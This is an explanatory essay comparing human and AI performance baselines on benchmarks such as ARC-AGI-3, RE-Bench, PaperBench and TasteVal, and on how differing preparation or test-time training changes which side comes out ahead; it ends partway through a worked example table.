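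ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. (*ARC-AGI-3* gives 486 participants and 414 candidate games, most of which were left out of the final set.) Each person attended one 90-minute session and received about $130, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game. Staff asked them to wrap up each attempt after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Participants knew which actions were available and received the same short prompt as the models.

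Each game's baseline comes from participants' first run at that game, but it was usually not their first game of this kind. They played about nine games per session, so they could get better at working out unfamiliar rules. They could also restart the level they were on, which gave them a little practice within their single attempt.

As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that people solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people finished each one. In the data for the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, people finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80. Many came close. On bp35, for example, another four players completed eight of the nine levels.

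### Scoring a level

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

(human baseline actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it. If the number of these players is even, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts.

Suppose four people completed a level in 14, 18, 20 and 31 actions. The baseline is 20. A model that takes 20 actions scores 100%, one that takes 25 scores 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. A model that takes 16 would score 156%, but scores are capped at 115%. (*ARC-AGI-3* prints a slightly different rule, which applies the cap before squaring and would allow 132%.) A model that fails to complete the level scores zero.

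Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. A model that matches the baseline on the first four levels and takes twice as many actions on the fifth gets

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 15 = 75%

If a model never completes the fifth level of a five-level game, it can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, on that game, however efficiently it played the other levels. The final score is the average over all games.

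To save money, the foundation also stops a model that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn only 4%. But a model stopped on level 2 also can't attempt the later levels, which carry more weight.

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's action count. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median player's count and raised the score cap from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize explains that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the lowest possible action count, so a very tight baseline partly measured luck. It adds that under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

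On the hardest levels, the new baseline is the same as the old one. When only two or three people complete a level, the median under ARC Prize's rule is still the second-best player's result. Five of the 25 public games had only two or three finishers.

### From below 1% to 99.9% in six months

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
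| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

(The scores from July onward come from ARC Prize's *Results*.)

Early models rarely learned how a game worked. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often identified what a key did but not what it was for, or mistook a game for a familiar one such as Tetris or Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did. The idea happened to work on that level, but Opus kept using it and failed the next one. A low action count on a single level can therefore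 be luck, which is one argument for giving later levels more weight.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations. Neither harness changes the model's weights, so Astra adapted to each game entirely through notes and reasoning.

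Its notes were compact and exact. In one game, it invented a shorthand that listed each button's coordinates next to what the button did, and wrote its plans in the same shorthand.

Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. It still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when reasoning was set to "none". People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions of the human study, although no participant had a memory as exact as Astra's notes. ARC Prize points out that participants had no scratch pad and no way to run code. It therefore treats a third set of runs, in which Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners, as results for the model and its tools combined.

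With the Provider Adapter at the highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that leading models usually play a game about as efficiently as people once they understand it. It had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models could finish the games.

Because the score for each level is capped, a model that uses 7% fewer actions than the baseline gets the same maximum score as one that uses 50% fewer. The difference between 99.95% for GPT-6 and 100% for GPT-6.2 therefore doesn't show which model learns faster.

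### StochasticGoose, which trained as it played

StochasticGoose, which won a preview competition in summer 2025, updated its weights during play. Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, an independent research lab, built it in two weeks, when only three games were public and three more were hidden. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), Smit says that a network trained in advance on the three public games would have overfitted to them, so test-time training seemed the better choice.

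Ordinary reinforcement learning was a poor fit, however, because the only reward in a game comes from completing a level, and the agent never plays that level again. Smit needed a signal the agent could learn from at every step, and chose whether an action changed the picture. There are more than 4,000 possible actions, mostly clicks on different cells, and many do nothing. Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3* describes a small network that learns from each attempt which actions change the picture and then favours those actions. On reaching a new level, the agent discards its stored experience and resets the network, whereas a person would start to benefit from what they had learned.

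StochasticGoose scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). It took 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per completed level. In vc33, one of the preview games, people need fewer than five actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. StochasticGoose made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect in that game before it learned which cells respond.

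Machine Learning Street Talk attributes the method's later collapse to action-efficiency scoring and unseen games, but the preview had already used hidden games and scored efficiency. Smit also points to the foundation's redesign of the games. A timer bar now changes the picture even after a useless action, which leaves the network much less to learn from. The designers also rejected any level that random play solves more than once in 10,000 tries. The collapse is therefore not a clean test of whether counting actions defeats training during play.

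The action limit alone would probably have been enough, though. Smit aimed for the network to start choosing useful actions within about a thousand steps, but the official test stops a model after 250 actions on a level where the human median is 50 actions.

Tufa Labs' next entry, The Duck, won the first milestone prize in the foundation's 2026 competition. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes it as a 27-billion-parameter language model that plays by writing and running Python code. A language model starts with information about mazes, which StochasticGoose lacked, so it needs far fewer actions to recognise one.

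### What costs an action and what is free

In ARC-AGI-3, a system could update its weights between two actions without losing points, just as it could take notes or reason for longer. It might, for instance, build a simulation of the game from what it has seen and practise inside it, as some of the Atari systems do. Only methods that need many trials in the real game lose points. Under the same scoring, training on altered copies of a puzzle would carry no penalty, while TTT-Discover's 25,600 scored attempts at one problem would carry a very large one.

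This is consistent with Chollet's definition, but the people in the study had reason to hurry. They had about 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each game they finished, with nothing extra for saving actions. Pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working out the answer first, so people might have used fewer actions with more time or a reward for saving them. The models had no explicit reason to save actions either, since the launch prompt told them only to win, but they could think longer without penalty. According to the Tufa Labs team, an agent has to beat people on actions to score 100% but can take as long as it likes.

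Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize puts human participants' pay at $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

The "human median" that Astra beat also leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. Only two of the 14 players finished the last level of bp35, and the baseline comes from the slower of the two. If the other 12 were ranked last, the median player would be someone who never completed the level. Astra's result is therefore more impressive compared with a typical participant than with the official baseline. A baseline that depends on two people is also unreliable, because one lucky or wasteful player can change it a lot.

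A baseline set by practised players would be much harder to beat. Some people who replayed the preview games many times reached the theoretical minimum number of actions. The foundation excludes such runs because they would measure memory as well as learning, and it holds the models to a first run too. Astra beat the first-run median on 96% of levels, which is good evidence that it needs less trial and error than people do when a game is new to them, but not that it would beat someone who knows the game.

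### Critics of the scoring

Several objections come from the Tufa Labs team, who compete on the benchmark and whose company sponsors Machine Learning Street Talk. They argued that the original baseline was almost impossible to match because a player would have had to equal the second-best person on every level. The foundation's switch to the median largely resolves this problem, except on levels that very few people complete.

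They also warned that scores are easy to misread. An agent that scores 36% may have finished far more than 36% of the games, but inefficiently. In a five-level game, for example, an agent could score 40% by matching the baseline on three levels and then getting stuck, or by completing all five with 58% more actions than the baseline. The foundation adapted the squared ratio from a measure used in robot navigation and defends it as a way to separate nearly human play from wasteful play. It does that, but a separate count of completed levels would make the scores much easier to interpret.

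The longest-running dispute was over harnesses. At launch, the foundation excluded custom harnesses from its official scores, arguing that the results would partly reflect the intelligence of the people who designed them. One harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another game, bp35. The Tufa Labs team replied that most people who can play these games have played many others, so they already have the habits of thought that a harness supplies.

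Astra's results partly support the critics. A harness with nothing specific to these games added 36 percentage points, so the Standard harness had understated what the model could do. The foundation now reports both scores. Still, Opus 4.6's failure on bp35 suggests that poor memory was not the only weakness of early 2026 models.

As the argument about gaming habits shows, counting actions accounts for the experience term in Chollet's formula but not the priors. Suppose two players reach the same skill on equally difficult material, one with priors of 0.8 and experience of 0.2, the other with priors of 0.3 and experience of 0.4. The first player needs half as much experience and would score higher on ARC-AGI-3. By Chollet's formula the second is more intelligent, because their priors and experience add up to 0.7, compared with 1.0 for the first.

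The foundation tries to keep priors similar by avoiding words, numbers and cultural symbols and by making the hidden games unlike the public ones. But developers could have trained models released after March 2026 on similar games, as with the earlier ARC puzzles. People's priors vary too. A member of the Tufa Labs team showed a game to a friend, a professional esports player, who completed the first level in three seconds without a wasted move.

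## RE-Bench: experts and agents given the same number of hours

ARC-AGI-3 counts actions and lets players think for as long as they like. Evaluations of research skill usually limit working time instead. RE-Bench, which the AI evaluation organisation METR released in 2024, gives machine-learning experts and AI agents the same research-engineering tasks and compares what they achieve in a fixed number of hours. The experts already know the field, but they have to learn each task within those hours.

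### Seven tasks, eight hours each

The goal in each of the seven tasks is to get the best possible score, which a program calculates. One task is to shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model. Another is to repair a language model whose table of word representations is in the wrong order. A third is to write prompts and software that help an old model, GPT-3.5, solve programming problems. On the speed tasks, the score depends on the logarithm of the running time, so going from 300 seconds to 150 counts as much as going from 100 to 50.

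*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's participants as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience. On RE-Bench, participants had eight hours per task and were told to score as high as they could.

The experts could also use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues say may have raised the human scores. The baseline therefore measures experts working with the AI assistants of the time. If METR repeated the study with today's assistants, the human scores would probably rise even if the experts were no more skilled.

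Experts spent some of their eight hours refreshing their memory, which a language model rarely needs to do. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts at METR's tasks and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port.

### A pass mark from a day's work

Kwa and colleagues wanted to measure how long a task a model can handle, and for that they had to decide whether each attempt had succeeded. On RE-Bench they set the pass mark for each task at the average score of people who had worked on it for between seven and nine hours, and they counted every task as eight hours long. They combined these tasks with many shorter ones and fitted the curve

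p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes people, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The model's time horizon, h, is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

An average can be a hard or an easy pass mark, depending on how the scores are spread. If five experts score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.6, the average is 0.6, and four of the five would fail.

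Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to their own participants. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, so their time horizon should have been around eight hours, but it was about 1.5. Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or abandon hard tasks for better-paying ones. Still, a model with an eight-hour horizon would be well ahead of the people whose working times define the scale, at least as those people actually behaved.

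How much people get done in an hour also depends on their preparation. In a side experiment, outside contractors working on real problems in one of METR's own code repositories took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so Kwa and colleagues suggest that time horizons reflect how long tasks take someone with little background on the project. All seven RE-Bench tasks are new to the participants, so their scores also reflect the work of people with little background on the task.

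### When people overtook o1

On RE-Bench, the agents of 2024 did better than people at first but fell behind when both had more time. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) reports the same pattern on a longer task, which is to replicate a recent machine-learning paper, writing all the code from scratch. A language model grades each attempt using a detailed marking scheme, which was drawn up with one of the paper's original authors and gives credit for partial progress.

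Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted four of the papers, with three separate attempts at each paper. The researchers matched people to the papers they felt most confident about. Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks and could use AI assistants. After the first week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued.

OpenAI's o1, which ran for 36 hours, led early on, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still digesting the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours. On the three papers with long human attempts, people scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. Another 12 hours would probably have helped o1 little, since its score had levelled off so early.

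The hours counted for human participants don't exactly match the hours they worked. If a participant's computer ran an experiment overnight, that time counted even though the participant was asleep. Time away from the task didn't count, but over four part-time weeks participants had plenty of it to think about the problem.

In a six-hour test, o1 would therefore have appeared better than the participants at replicating research, but in a two-day test it would have appeared worse.

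### RE-Bench scores in 2026

Newer models have much higher scores on RE-Bench. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average human-normalised score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On the fine-tuning script, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution takes 94.

Google DeepMind describes this as double the human baseline score, which is correct when measured by speed. On a logarithmic scale, the model improved on the original script about 1.6 times as much as the human solution did. The margin is large by either measure, but Google DeepMind judged that the model's average across all the tasks was below the alert threshold for automated AI research in its safety policy.

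These scores do not show whether people would still overtake the agents if both had more time. Finding a crossover requires scores at several time budgets, but the model card gives only one average score and no time budget. A reference solution is also a different standard from METR's pass mark, so the score of 1.27 does not show what share of experts the model would beat after eight hours.

### TasteVal: experts who studied first

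*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave its experts time to prepare, provides better evidence on current models. It tests how well a researcher designs experiments and learns from the results, which is one part of research taste. Its eight new tasks cover areas such as choosing training data for a language model and predicting human preferences.

The work was split between two roles to keep programming skill out of the comparison. The person or model under test was the Researcher, who described an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the Coder, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8 and did not know whether a person or a model was giving the instructions.

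Each person or model had one H100 graphics chip and could run one experiment at a time. An attempt ended after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. Only experiments and scoring counted toward the 40 hours, so people and models could think without using them up.

The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each was given only a high-level summary of the problem and spent between 4 and 16 paid hours reading up on the relevant field and writing a short literature review. During the task, they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

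At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model made six attempts per task, and its score is their average. This favours the experts, because if a model's runs were exactly as good as an expert's, one run would beat the best of three experts only a quarter of the time.

### Twice the result per hour of computing

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing each side needed to reach the final score of whichever side did worse. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finished behind, the multiplier is below 1. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.07, which means that the experts needed about 7% of the budget, or less than three hours, to get as far as o1 did in 40.

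A second measure, the performance multiplier, ignores speed and compares final scores, with 0 for a weak starting solution and 1 for the expert.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
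| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 (0.24–1.11) | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 (0.24–0.85) | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the experts' 1.00. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and results varied enormously between them. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Opus 5.0 rather than directly with the experts, then converted the results using a ratio that differed by up to a factor of nine between tasks. They are more confident in the trend, which is that the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

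Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with less than half the computing, but with the full budget it finished only 14% further above the starting solution than they did. This would be expected if progress slows late in a run, because a small lead in the final score can then correspond to many hours.

The experts proposed an average of 49 experiments per run, compared with about 24 for Opus 5.5, and usually changed one thing at a time. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the results varied by chance and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

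The experts spent some of their working time learning the basics of the setup, even though they had relevant research experience and had done up to 16 hours of reading beforehand. An automatic monitor rejected descriptions that were too vague for the Coder to follow, and it rejected experts' descriptions far more often than recent models'. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 hours of computing than in the first 10. Rejections used no computing time, so they hardly affect the compute multiplier.

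The effect of the reading is unknown because every expert did it. Reviewing the literature probably saved them from spending their first few experiments on ideas others had already tried. The models could also search the literature, but they did so during the run.

### Does the crossover remain?

TasteVal shows no sign of the experts catching up within its time limit. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every run had stopped earlier, and Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every budget from 10 to 40 hours. They found no clear evidence that experts would overtake the model with more computing, though no run continued past 40 hours.

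Newer models are also less likely to get stuck the way o1 did, though it still happens often. In the last quarter of the computing budget, after the first 30 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved their solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

The tasks may suit models, however, because each one provides a quick and reliable score, which real research problems often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had been given the score, so 0.54 is a lower limit on what the multiplier would be if they had also worked without it.

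In a 2026 comparison on a much longer problem, people did overtake agents. The problem, RectJoin, comes from a two-week AtCoder contest held in 2022, in which contestants had to write a program that draws as many valuable rectangles as possible on a grid of dots. Researchers recreated the contest with the evaluation software of FrontierCS, a benchmark of open-ended computing problems, and gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 five runs of 24 hours each. Both agents improved quickly for a few hours and had levelled off by the end of the day. The top contestants started more slowly, kept improving for days and finished far ahead.

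To judge whether an agent was learning during a run, the researchers compared it with one that only kept trying. Suppose one side makes a independent attempts and the other makes b, all of the same quality. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the first side wins with probability

a / (a + b)

Doubling the number of attempts gives 2-to-1 odds of beating the original result, which equals about 120 points on the Elo scale used in chess ratings. An agent that gains more than this each time its hours double is doing better than it would by just making repeated attempts. By the end of the 24 hours, both agents were gaining less, while the top contestants gained more over the longer run.

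The contestants have one advantage in this comparison because the researchers picked them from the top 10 and top 50 of the final standings, which mostly excluded people who levelled off early. The researchers counted all five of the agents' runs.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 also did worse than the experts on TasteVal, with multipliers of 0.40 and 0.47. The models that beat the experts on TasteVal are newer and have not been tested on RectJoin. The crossover has probably moved to longer time budgets as models have improved, but only a contest of several days with current models would show where it is now, or whether it still exists.

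### Where training would go in the budget

None of these evaluations changed the weights of the model under test. If one did, the organisers would have to decide how to count the training against the model's budget. The decision would hardly matter for a method like the one that solved ARC puzzles, because about seven minutes of training per puzzle is under 2% of an eight-hour attempt. It would matter a great deal for AlphaProof, since even its smaller training budget, 1,200 chip-hours per problem, is 30 times what a TasteVal run allows, although the chips differ.

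In a hypothetical case, an expert needs 40 hours of experiments on one chip to reach a certain score. A model first trains on the task for three hours on ten chips, then reaches the same score after 20 hours of experiments on one chip.

| How the training counts | What the expert used | What the model used | Model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As unpaid preparation | 40 hours | 20 hours | 2.0 times |
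| As working time | 40 hours | 23 hours | 1.7 times |
| As computing | 40 chip-hours | 50 chip-hours | 0.8 times |

Counting training as working time is similar to how PaperBench counted people's hours, which included the time their computers ran unattended. It discourages training for too long, because three hours of training are only worthwhile if they save more than three hours later.

Measuring test-time training by the computing it uses removes the benefit of running many chips at once, and in this example it puts the model behind the expert. However, this measure includes the model's learning but not the expert's, since nobody counts the energy a brain uses.

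TasteVal left its experts' 4 to 16 hours of reading outside the budget, so treating a model's training as preparation is less generous than it looks. However, the experts had only a summary of the problem while they prepared, whereas test-time training by definition uses the task itself. The closest equivalent would be to give the model the same summary, let it train on whatever practice problems it could make from that, and start the clock when it received the actual task. Any weight updates after that would count as part of the attempt.

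TasteVal's existing rules would be even more lenient. They count the time that the run's own H100 is busy, but not the computing that the Researcher uses to think. If a company updated the Researcher's weights on its own servers, the training would use none of the 40 hours of H100 time, only some of the 120 hours of elapsed time allowed. The median model run took 48 of those 120 hours, leaving three days, which is enough for AlphaProof's training on an Olympiad problem.

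### Equal hours and parallel copies

As NVIDIA's Olympiad system showed, a shared time limit does not cap how much work machines can do. If 100 copies of a model work in parallel for eight hours, they do 800 hours of work in the time a single expert does eight.

The formula for repeated attempts implies that if one copy is exactly as good as the expert, the best result from nine copies working separately will beat the expert's 90% of the time. This assumes someone can identify the best of the nine results. That is easy on RE-Bench, where most tasks come with a scoring program, and harder where there is no reliable score.

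This problem matters in practice because an Opus 5.5 run on TasteVal cost $282 on average, while an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary, which is enough for 32 runs of the model. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided this by allowing one chip and one experiment at a time. They point out that a longer run gives a researcher more rounds of learning from results, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round.

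Test-time training depends on both parallel attempts and sequential steps. With enough chips, TTT-Discover could make all 512 attempts in a training step at once, but each of its 50 steps has to wait for the one before. More hardware can shorten the steps without reducing their number, so we can infer something about the number of steps from the elapsed time, but very little about the number of attempts.

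Trained copies can also share what they learn, because all the attempts in one of those steps update the same set of weights. An adapter trained once on a task can then be loaded into any number of copies with almost no extra work. By contrast, TasteVal's 24 experts each had to do their own reading.

These comparisons also leave out some of the human hours. PaperBench's 48-hour score is the best of three people's scores, and the 48 hours don't include the time the other two spent. TasteVal had an average of three experts per task, who worked a median of 67 hours each, so finding each baseline took roughly 200 hours of expert work.

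## Ways to match preparation, and how the choice can reverse the result

Besides counting a model's training toward its time limit, researchers have proposed other ways to make its preparation comparable with people's. These include putting both under the same constraints, giving them the same instructions and examples, and training every model on the task before testing it. The choice of method can change whether people or models come out ahead, even when nobody disputes the scores.

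### The same constraints for both sides

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a method from research on infants. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but in a puppet show they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know about gravity but can't control their hands well enough to show it. Firestone argues that researchers should rule out obstacles like this before concluding that a machine lacks an ability people have.

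One way to match preparation is to give the machine a human limitation. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers, fooling them required changes so visible that people who saw the picture briefly also mistook the cat for a dog.

People can also be given the machine's constraints. Some classifiers give certain patterns of visual noise seemingly absurd labels, such as "crossword puzzle", because they have to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from the same list, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

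Sometimes equal conditions make no sense, as when testing how rats respond to rewards by paying them in dollars. Firestone recommends instead giving each side the version of the task that suits it. Earlier work had found that people's accuracy at recognising objects in cropped photographs collapses when the crop reaches a critical size, while a machine's accuracy declines gradually. However, those crops came from experiments on people. When Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, derived crops from the machine's own responses, the difference disappeared.

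Other differences remain when the test is fair. In one puzzle about whether two shapes are the same, people needed six examples, while the best network of a common type was not significantly better than chance after a million.

Most of Firestone's cases concern what people and models can see and how they may answer. Practice is harder to equalise because it changes the ability itself, not just how the ability shows. Firestone's approach could justify barring the model from training, letting people practise for days, or letting each prepare in its own way. It doesn't specify how much human practice is equivalent to a given amount of model training.

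### A language test in which only people had practised

In the ARC and Olympiad comparisons, the model had the extra preparation, but *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a case in which people had it.

Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, where a verb has to agree with a distant subject, and people did better. ("The keys that the man beside the doors holds are rusty" is a mild example.) Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

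The models' weights never changed, and a few examples in a prompt probably match a short training session more closely than fine-tuning would. The case also shows that a frozen model with a bare prompt is not necessarily a neutral control. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers readily suspect that a machine's good score overstates its ability, but almost never that a bad score understates it.

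### Training every model before the test

Unequal preparation is common among models and hard to detect, because developers rarely publish their training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) proposes addressing this by giving every model the same large amount of training on the kind of task in the test, but not on the test questions.

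They compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. To separate preparation from size, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing spent on its original training, and r is the score from guessing. The constant c marks the point at which models start to beat guessing, and α sets how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage for the same amount of computing.

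| Comparison | Difference on MMLU (points) | Difference on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer models against older ones, after the same task training for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with task training against older models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |

The newer models' lead vanished once every model had prepared, and the researchers could produce a similar lead by training only some of the older models. When they asked the MMLU questions without listing the answer options, the newer models led by only 0.8 points, which suggests they were better at multiple-choice tests rather than more knowledgeable.

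Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their proposal to how the organisers of the 1968 Olympics handled altitude training. The Games were in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. τ is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Equal training raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks agreed on the order of 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%.

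Zhang and colleagues would keep tests of models as released, which show how ready a model is for use, alongside tests after training, which show its potential. Human baselines from first-time and practised participants differ in much the same way, so comparing an adapted model with first-time participants compares the model's potential with the participants' readiness.

Neither study included people, and people could not have followed the same programme. The MMLU training set had about 100,000 examples, so a person spending a minute on each would need 208 eight-hour days to go through it once, and the models went through it three times. "The same training" is also ambiguous when comparing models. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave one small model 1,000 worked solutions from each of four sources in turn, and its score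 on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

### A doctors' baseline and a model that practised

Wang and Heckel avoid choosing training material by using the test questions. The model first trains on one question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then trains toward its own majority answers on the other questions, as in *TTRL*. On GSM8K, this took 6.6 times as long as running the test alone, while ordinary training beforehand took 32 times as long.

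They applied the method to a benchmark of hospital cases, in which the model must diagnose the patient from their history, examination, laboratory results and scans. The accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. A medical model's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two small general models became about as accurate as doctors.

Wang and Heckel took the doctors' scores from an earlier study and did not offer doctors a round of practice like the one the models received. Their method equalises preparation among the models but makes it less equal between the models and the doctors.

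The researchers would reply that training only familiarised the models with the format and revealed knowledge they already had. A mathematics test gives this some support. The researchers trained models on half of the questions, and the models did almost as well on the other half, so the models had not merely adjusted to particular questions. But a model that had become better at mathematics would pass the same check. Doctors may also have found the benchmark's format unfamiliar, and only giving them a practice session would show how much that lowered their scores.

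This kind of practice can also go wrong. When Wang and Heckel skipped the single question with a known answer, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because the majority vote rewards agreement even when the answer is wrong.

### What to record and what to keep the same

Later researchers can match preparation only if the original researchers recorded it. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Position* and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. They propose a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines. To compare people with an adapted model, researchers need to know at least three things about the human participants: how much training they had, what encouraged them to make an effort, and how long they worked.

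*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is more specific about conditions. It recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, worked examples (if any), response format and access to tools. The human participants should be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The result is the percentage of them that the system outperforms, with speed measured separately.

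These rules would have prevented the mismatch that Lampinen found, but they help much less with test-time training. If a person and a model both receive three solved puzzles, they have had the same examples, even if the model then trains on hundreds of altered copies.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools or modules. On that principle, a system that trains itself on each task should be allowed to do so. They caution that the score then depends on what surrounds the model, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator, so they want people to have the same tools as the machine. Extending this to training would naturally mean giving people time to practise, and evaluators would have to decide how much.

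### An invented example

Suppose people score 40% on a test at first sight, 55% after 5 hours of practice and 68% after 20 hours. A model scores 45% with frozen weights. A training run that costs $500 and takes 20 hours raises it to 66%. An hour of a person's time costs $100. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Rule for the comparison | People's practice | People's score | Model's score | Who is ahead |
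|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation for either side | None | 40% | 45% | Model, by 5 points |
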